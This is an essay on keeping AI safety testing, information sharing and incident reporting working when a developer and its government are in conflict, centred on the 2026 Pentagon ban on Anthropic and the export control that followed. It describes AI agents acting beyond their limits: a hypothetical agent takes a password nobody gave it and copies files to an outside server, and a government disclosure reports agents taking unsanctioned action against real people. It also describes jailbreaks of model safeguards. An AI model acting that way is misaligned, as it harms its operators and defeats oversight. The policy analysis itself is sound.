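# Keeping AI safety cooperation alive when a developer and its government are in conflict

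## The safety channels between AI developers and governments

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, share much information with governments that they do not share with the public. They let officials test models before release, warn them about weaknesses and dangerous capabilities, and report when something has gone wrong. Governments share some information in return. A safety channel is a regular route for these exchanges. In the United States and Britain, most of these exchanges rest on voluntary agreements, so either side can in principle withdraw.

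Governments that work with AI developers on safety also buy from them, regulate them and sometimes sanction them. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was in open conflict with parts of the US government while other parts had an agreement to test its models. Whether safety work can survive such a conflict depends on what passes through each channel and who receives it.

### Three channels

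In pre-release testing, outsiders examine a model and its safeguards before the public can use it. The other two channels, information sharing and incident reporting, are easier to confuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, distinguished them in its slides for a government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Developers, researchers and governments share information continuously and in several directions, for learning and prevention. An incident report is a formal, one-way notice that a company sends to an authority within a set time after an event that meets some definition, so that the authority can oversee the industry.

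The Forum also warned against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. The worry seems fair, even though the Forum is a trade body with an obvious interest in keeping those duties light. An engineer who mentions an odd result on a weekly call with officials should know whether that counts as filing a report.

The definition of an incident is less settled. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that ran the workshop, used a broad definition in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covering attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency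 (CISA), more narrowly defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. A near miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

### One model, followed through

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron in six weeks. It gives a government testing body two versions, one as customers will get it and one without safeguards. The testers need the second version because a refusal reveals very little about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Government specialists with security clearances then test Heron in a classified facility. They can tell a workable weapons design from a plausible but wrong one, which the developer's staff may be unable to do because some of the necessary knowledge is secret. The specialists report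 that Heron is more helpful than expected at one dangerous step, and the developer tightens its filters before launch.

Two weeks after a model's release, an outside researcher finds a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. The developer explains the method to officials and adds that other companies' models probably share the flaw. The officials reply that a criminal group has been trying something similar.

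In the third month, a company asks an agent running on Heron to tidy its cloud storage. The agent finds a password that nobody gave it and copies files to an outside server. This is a control incident under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA adopted. It would not be one if a hacker had tricked the agent into doing the same thing, because the definition excludes actions that an adversary instructs. If a monitor had blocked the copying at the last moment, it would probably be a near miss. The developer sends a report of what happened to the authorities. "Notify Government" is the ninth of the ten practices in the document, all of which are voluntary.

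Governments can also have AI safety incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. Testers that handle dangerous models may therefore also have a duty to report incidents.

By the end of Heron's third month, the government holds test results from a version without safeguards, a method for defeating the safeguards on the public version, and a written account of a failure. All of this helps officials protect people, but it would also help an official who wanted grounds for restricting Heron or a government lawyer preparing a case against its maker.

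### What each side gets

Developers take that risk because governments know things that they do not. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft wrote that combining government expertise with its own experience of running AI at scale helps both better anticipate national security and public safety risks. It also expected the work to build public trust in advanced AI. Microsoft was describing its own partnership, but the point about expertise holds regardless of motive, because a private firm cannot gain classified knowledge of weapons or hostile states' hacking operations through hiring.

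Cooperation with developers gives governments access to new models before release. Without it, officials get access only when the public does, and with the model's safeguards on. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued for a testing body on the grounds that governments need their own technical expertise to act responsibly in such a new and fast-moving field. To develop that expertise, governments need models to work on, and the most informative ones are those the public has not yet seen.

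### The two testing bodies

In the United States, the main civilian counterpart for developers is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit inside NIST. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to reform it, rename it CAISI, and make it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it made that year's agreements under the name CAISI.

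CAISI's mandate is wider than safety. Its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also lists assessing foreign models, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and ensuring US dominance of international standards. A developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model is therefore giving it to a technical tester that also has a role in trade and industrial policy.

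*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by Garance Burke of the Associated Press and published by ABC News, describes a difficult year for CAISI. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has since also served as acting director. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two anonymous former officials told Burke that the White House had recently asked the unit's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear this will politicise the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring money and standing. There are competing proposals for where to place the unit. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

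The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind and works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under wider memoranda between those companies and the British government.

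UK AISI describes itself as an "independent technical partner to labs", but it also undertakes to keep policymakers informed, including the US government and national security partners as well as British ministers. It also works directly with its US counterpart, CAISI. In July 2026 they published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer in conflict with the US government can therefore keep working with UK AISI, but UK AISI may share its findings with that government.

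### The American agreements

The US government announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The agreements would give NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US lawmakers, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier company.

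CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines their terms. CAISI may evaluate models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing can take place in classified environments. Evaluators from across government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

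These terms improve the tests, but several of them also make it harder to keep a dispute out. "Across government" can include the department a developer is in conflict with; NIST lists the Department of Defense among CAISI's evaluation partners. The announcement contains no rule for what happens to a test or its results if a dispute begins partway through.

A second route opened a month later, on 2 June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models whose hacking capabilities pass a classified threshold. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which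 models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this lets the same party set the standard and decide which models meet it. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which makes the arrangement harder for a developer in conflict with the Pentagon.

All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence. The commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 give some idea of how well voluntary arrangements hold. One was to share information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average was 53%, ranging from 13%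 for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The scores measure only visible compliance, since a company may have done more than it disclosed. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, and breaking them carried no penalty.

The government is no more bound to these arrangements than the companies are. It reopened the 2024 agreements when its priorities changed, and no law requires it to keep testing a company's models while it is suing that company.

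### Four kinds of conflict

Some conflicts are about contract terms. The government is a customer, and the two sides disagree about what it may do with the model or what the developer must provide. The government can buy from another developer or go much further, as the Pentagon did with its 2026 ban on Anthropic. Such a dispute doesn't need to involve the safety channels, and when it spreads into safety work anyway, that is called spillover.

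Conflicts over regulation or enforcement are harder to keep separate from the safety channels because both concern the same facts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published safety framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The report on Heron's stolen files might be the best evidence that its developer had broken such a framework. Whoever reads the report has to decide whether to learn from it or use it for enforcement. They may not be able to do both for long, because other developers will see how the report was used and may share less.

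Commercial interests can also cause conflict. A month of government access before release costs a developer money if a rival launches in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that take part to face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of adversarial testing, much of which they regard as trade secrets. The government also helps choose the trusted partners who get a model early. The Federation of American Scientists found no public criteria for the choice, and a developer and an agency could easily disagree about it.

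Political conflict can change the terms of a developer's testing even when the government has no grievance against any particular company. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and his administration later renamed the US institute and renegotiated its agreements.

Real disputes mix these kinds, and a disagreement over a contract can quickly turn political. Distinguishing them is still useful, because a rule that keeps procurement staff away from test results would help a lot in a contract dispute but very little against a new administration that wants to rewrite the tester's mandate.

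### What insulation means

Insulation consists of the rules and arrangements that keep a safety channel working during a dispute and stop either party from using its contents as leverage. For example, a clause can require testing to continue during a lawsuit, and a use limit can restrict what the recipient of safety information may do with it. If an agreement has only the testing clause, officials can use the results against the developer. If it has only the use limit, the existing results are protected but testing can stop.

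Insulation does not give the developer immunity. If Heron's maker broke the law, a prosecutor can still demand its server logs, question its engineers and take it to court. A use limit would only prevent the prosecutor from building the case on the incident report itself. An important drafting choice is whether the limit also covers evidence that investigators found only because of the report.

Insulation also differs from secrecy, which controls who may see information. Insulation controls what those people may then do with it and whether the channel stays open. The White House order covers both kinds of protection, calling for "use" requirements as well as confidentiality and nondisclosure. However, its closing provisions leave every agency's existing legal powers intact and create no right that a company could enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under the order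 if it believed an agency had misused its test results. The framework written under the order may offer more, but officials finalised it in August 2026 and had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A channel can be insulated without being secret, since a tester could publish everything it finds and keep working with a company throughout a lawsuit. Nor does more secrecy necessarily add insulation. CAISI's decision to stop publishing made its work less visible but gave developers no new protection against misuse of the results.

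## The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic and its effect on safety work

In early 2026, a disagreement about two clauses in a military contract grew into a ban on Anthropic across the US government. The ban made no exception for safety work, so it put the company's safety channels at risk even though the dispute was not about them. Much of the evidence for this effect became public through the lawsuits that followed.

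### From a contract clause to a government-wide ban

Before the dispute, Anthropic was a well-regarded supplier. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a largely undisputed history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

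Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what military users asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do for surveillance. He also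 offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Some of this correspondence was effectively safety information. Judge Lin found that in one email Amodei based the proposed limits on how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Safety channels are meant to carry such warnings, but this one went to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating the contract and later wrote the case for the ban.

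Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since a product can't easily be both a danger and indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

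The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The phase-out gave the military time to replace Claude, but neither announcement mentioned model testing, safeguards research or warnings about threats.

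The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two different statutes. Such a designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it bars the product from specified government systems and contracts. As of September 2026, no other American company had received one, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's public database of court cases.

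Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum, citing Anthropic's insistence on its terms, its ability to change the model and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment for one of the two designations to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

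### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March, as the statutes required. The first designation rested on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, and a company can challenge a designation under that section in a federal trial court. The second rested on section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under that act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

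The two definitions of supply-chain risk are similar but differ in two ways that mattered. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 covers acts by any person and uses "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at open arguments about contract terms. She also found procedural failures: the statute requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones he considered, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives.

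The Pentagon and outside cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, which is a less intrusive measure than a ban. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. Government lawyers first argued that the company might interfere during an operation, then argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. Judge Lin noted that the record contained no explanation of why testing would fail to catch such tampering.

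She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech. She relied heavily on officials' own written statements about the company's "arrogance", rhetoric and ideology. She further held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 8 April, when it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon secures AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did not weigh the loss of safety cooperation, though it would have harmed people who were not parties to the case.

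On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the AI news site Bot Mutiny, gives a detailed account of the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 requires no bad motive. The definition, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber".

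A serious military concern underlies the ban. Katsas worried that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, according to a Reuters report in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A commander has reason to care about such failures whether or not the supplier means well.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so required intentional subversion by deceptive means. On her reading, the statute would not cover an honest supplier that openly enforced its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk designation.

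The two judgments conflict less on the statutes than their outcomes suggest, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower section 3252. But the courts disagreed on speech and notice. Lin found retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. The majority also held that urgency justified acting before giving Anthropic a chance to respond, and that any failure to follow the statute's notice procedure was harmless because the company later responded and still lost.

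The majority's reading of "manipulate" could matter well beyond this contract, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests and retrains them as it learns about new dangers. This is standard safety work, but the court treated that kind of control over a product as a source of risk. The ruling does not expose every developer that updates its safeguards, because the secretary must still find a danger to national security. Good intentions are no defence, though, and a developer that tells the Pentagon about a planned safety restriction may be giving it evidence for that finding.

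Contractors have a similar worry. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool. CCIA had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and its members sell to the government, so it has a stake in the issue. Henderson, who has no such stake, reached much the same view of the consequences.

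Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its four arguments:

- The majority's reading of the statute gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility.
- The Pentagon skipped the statute's notice requirement on the strength of one conclusory sentence about urgency.
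- The Constitution requires notice before a national-security designation unless the government shows a particular need to act first.
- The majority overlooked the Pentagon's own words when it found no retaliation.

The petition was still undecided in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because, since 2018, it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing might not change the result. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was also still pending in October.

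For now, the president's order, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the section 3252 designation have no effect. The section 4713 designation remains in force, but it concerns the Pentagon's own supply chain. Much of the safety cooperation that looks like defiance of the ban took place after a court had blocked most of the ban.

### The first weeks: nuclear work stops

Federal agencies applied the president's order quickly and broadly. Within days the Treasury and the State Department were dropping Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools with firewalls. Offices in the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, removed Anthropic's products from their systems. Most of these actions concerned Claude as office software, so they affected safety work only indirectly, if at all.

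The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear arsenal and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, had been helping Anthropic keep Claude from assisting weapons builders. Anthropic lacked the classified knowledge that can be needed to tell a student's question about reactor physics from a step towards a weapon. The two had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. It was 96% accurate in preliminary testing.

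In early March the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" on NNSA-funded projects where they were using Anthropic's models, and it issued "stop-work" orders to the company. Judge Lin's order cites government documents for both facts, so they are stronger evidence than press reports that the dispute threatened nuclear safety research. The Energy Department was also reportedly reviewing its contracts with Anthropic. Lin did not say which projects the stop-work orders covered, so the orders alone do not show that the classifier partnership ended. But the instruction to pause was broad enough to cover joint safeguards work that used Claude, and the NNSA was Anthropic's partner in that work.

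A classifier that Anthropic runs on its own systems would keep running after a stop-work order, but its protection would gradually weaken. Users find new ways to phrase dangerous questions, and new models can answer questions that old ones could not, so someone with the right clearance has to keep checking what the classifier misses. Nobody would do this during a pause, and the company may be unable to tell how much worse its protection has become.

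Lin's first ruling removed the legal basis for the pause. The district court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies in the case from carrying out the president's order or maintaining any instruction that furthered it. It took effect at the start of April, after a seven-day delay, but did not require any paused work to resume. Agencies kept every lawful option they had before 27 February, including ending a voluntary partnership for ordinary reasons. In August Lin ruled that the Energy Department's actions had been unlawful, but she did not say whether the joint nuclear work had resumed.

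The ban may also have made people outside Anthropic more careful about what they said. A group of 38 people working in AI told Lin's court that the government's actions threatened to "chill" professional debate about the risks of frontier systems. The group supported Anthropic, and its claim was a prediction. But information sharing depends heavily on employees raising concerns informally, and an official memorandum had just treated a supplier's question about its own product as a warning sign.

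### Mythos and the return of cooperation

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos. It later gave access to government partners and put resources into securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. Judge Lin took these facts from an Anthropic executive's sworn declaration, which the government did not rebut.

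The evidence about what individual agencies did with Mythos is weaker. CAISI reportedly tested the model in April. This would be the clearest case of safety cooperation continuing despite the dispute, since CAISI's job is to examine unreleased models. It would also be odd, because other parts of the same department had removed Anthropic's products only weeks before.

By early April, the injunction prevented the Commerce Department from enforcing the president's order, and the remaining designation applied to the Pentagon, so CAISI could test Mythos without defying any ban still in force against it. Lin later found that Commerce, like NASA and three other agencies, had taken only interim steps to comply with the order and had never made a final decision to cut Anthropic off. That may have made it easier for CAISI to continue, though nothing in her findings shows that anyone planned it that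 way.

The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to explain. According to news reports cited in Lin's judgment, the NSA and NASA were deploying the model around mid-April. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose section 4713 designation was still in force. The D.C. Circuit had declined on 8 April to suspend it. The Pentagon's instructions allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so some continued use was permissible, but that does not explain taking on a new model. Either officials found a way round the designation for a model they wanted, or they did not think it applied. In court, the government offered no evidence to explain why it would pursue such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

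The NSA's use of Mythos also may not have been safety work. An intelligence agency might study the model to learn what an attacker could do with it, which would serve a safety purpose, or it might use the model to find weaknesses in other people's software, which would make it a customer. The reports Lin cited give little evidence of which it was, so the NSA's access is stronger evidence that the government wanted the model than that a safety channel was working.

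CISA, which helps protect civilian networks and critical infrastructure, reportedly lacked access to Mythos in April and began using it only later. It appears to have waited longer than an intelligence agency did, although it had perhaps the strongest defensive reason to see the model. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, had ordered the firewall blocks in March. Those blocks may have delayed CISA, but so may staffing, security checks or Anthropic's decisions about whom to include first.

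These accounts of CAISI, CISA and the NSA come from press reports, which often rely on unnamed officials. They deserve less weight than the stop-work orders, which are in the court record. The exact dates may be wrong, and "testing", "access" and "use" may not have meant the same thing at each agency.

In June the administration issued a standing rule, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which makes cutting off a supplier the default but lets an official grant waivers. This improves on the February order, which had a phase-out period but no exception for work the government might want to keep. A waiver could, in principle, preserve a project like the nuclear classifier.

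Someone has to request a waiver and an official has to grant it, probably while the dispute is at its worst and safety work is easy to overlook. That work may be part of a larger contract, as joint research often is, or may have no contract, as when the two sides informally exchange warnings. The official can also use the waiver to bargain. To protect safety work from the dispute, the exception would have to apply automatically, and anyone who wanted to stop the work would have to justify doing so.

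### Why some of the work survived

Very little of the safety cooperation seems to have survived by design. The president's order had no exception for safety work, and the NNSA's instructions to stop applied whether or not a project made Claude safer. Pentagon rules did assign the risk assessment to an intelligence official instead of the contract negotiator, but that separation failed the first time it mattered. The most effective protection was Lin's injunction, which she based on Anthropic's rights as a company and a speaker. A developer with the same safety channels but a weaker legal case would not have won an injunction.

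Official discretion explains more. Some agencies responded to the same presidential order with final terminations and others with temporary steps, and the White House was discussing collaboration with Amodei within two months of calling for a permanent break. Officials evidently could choose whether to cooperate, and a developer could not have known in advance what they would choose.

The government's need for Mythos probably strongly influenced those choices, though I would not treat it as the whole explanation. Cooperation resumed around a model with obvious uses in cyber defence, while the known stoppage affected nuclear work with less immediate benefits. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted the awkwardness of calling a company a security threat while hoping to use its technology against foreign adversaries.

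The nuclear work stopped before the injunction, and most of the work on Mythos came after it, so the court order could explain much of the difference. CISA's reported delay also fits poorly with the idea that access simply went wherever the need was greatest.

Anthropic's choices also mattered. It briefed officials and offered free help when it could have withheld Mythos from a government that was trying to exclude the company. Anthropic had commercial and legal reasons to appear cooperative, but the government still got the information.

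Lin then cited the Mythos discussions and Michael's friendly email of 4 March as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The inference was reasonable, but it creates a bad incentive. In the next dispute, a government lawyer who has read her judgment may advise an agency to suspend its safety contacts with a developer, because continuing them could undermine the government's case. A rule keeping such contacts out of evidence would remove that incentive, but it would also have deprived Anthropic of one of its better arguments.

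## The June 2026 export controls: a reported flaw becomes the ground for a sanction

The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic arose from a contract and disrupted safety work as a side effect. In June 2026, a safety finding itself led to a sanction. Researchers at Amazon found a way past a safeguard on a new Anthropic model, senior officials heard about it, and the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using the model. Anthropic then switched the model off for everyone.

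### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public, so its safeguards had to keep users from accessing the hacking capabilities that Anthropic was reserving for those partners.

Classifiers did much of that job by blocking requests that looked dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". Someone who barely gets past the classifier will usually reach only a harmless task that it was blocking out of caution.

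Before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. But on the day of the release Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team (the staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), wrote on X that the team had made "substantial progress" towards one. Within a few hours the team could get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports.

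Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Claude through its cloud business, had been testing Fable 5 too. Its researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities with a request that resembled ordinary defensive work. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding. Those officials had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before they should act.

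David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that White House officials had first asked Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic did not mention any such request in its statement on the order.

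Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It suspended access to both models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export controls restrict giving technology to foreigners, and US law can treat showing it to a foreigner in California as an export. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes Lutnick's stated concern with "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

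Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script to see when Fable 5 would stop responding and lost access at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

An export control was an odd tool for this problem. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and the order did not stop Americans from using the model. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had the capabilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to withhold. Officials may have included Mythos 5 because the two share an underlying model, but doing so cut off foreign defenders whom Anthropic had chosen to trust.

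### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing they did not already have. It found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. On 12 June Anthropic had complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence.

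Some security professionals agreed. The day after the order, Ma (2026) reported in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* that a cybersecurity chief executive had said the research was defensive. By 15 June, other experts were publicly urging the government to lift the ban (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). Defenders look for flaws in software to find out what to fix, so if the government treats a model's help with that task as a breach, defenders lose that help too.

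But Anthropic's case has a weakness. Anthropic later wrote that Fable 5's safeguards block the automatic generation of exploits, and it listed exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects to block. Amazon's researchers got the model to write exploit code at least once. The code may have been useless to a real attacker, since weaker models could write it too, but the classifiers were supposed to catch code of that kind.

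Officials never published a technical case, so accounts of their reasons come mainly from Sacks and unnamed sources. In a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), Sacks wrote that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails." He argued that if the guardrails fail, people who should not have Mythos's capabilities get them. Anthropic would struggle to dismiss this danger, because it describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

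Anthropic and Sacks were mostly arguing about different things. Anthropic measured what the technique had given its users, while Sacks worried about what the next technique might give them. For him, even a harmless bypass was evidence that the safeguards had gaps. UK AISI's results support his concern better than Amazon's do, because its testers were getting plainly malicious output and extending their method day by day. The Journal's reporting and Anthropic's later account both indicate that Amazon's finding prompted the order, though SiliconANGLE initially suspected UK AISI's.

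Sacks's argument is also hard to limit. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it warned that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. To answer that warning, the government would have needed to say how much resistance was enough. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

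### What happened to the testers

The order had no exception for safety testing. It covered foreign nationals anywhere, which would include most of UK AISI's staff, and Anthropic had in any case switched off both models for everyone. UK AISI therefore almost certainly lost access on the evening of 12 June. Three days earlier, it had announced progress towards a universal jailbreak, the most serious kind of flaw, and it seemed closer to finding one than any other tester.

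The British government spent that weekend asking Washington for an exemption. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Britain had asked for access in general, since companies and hospitals had lost the models too. An exemption for a handful of government testers would have been a much smaller concession.

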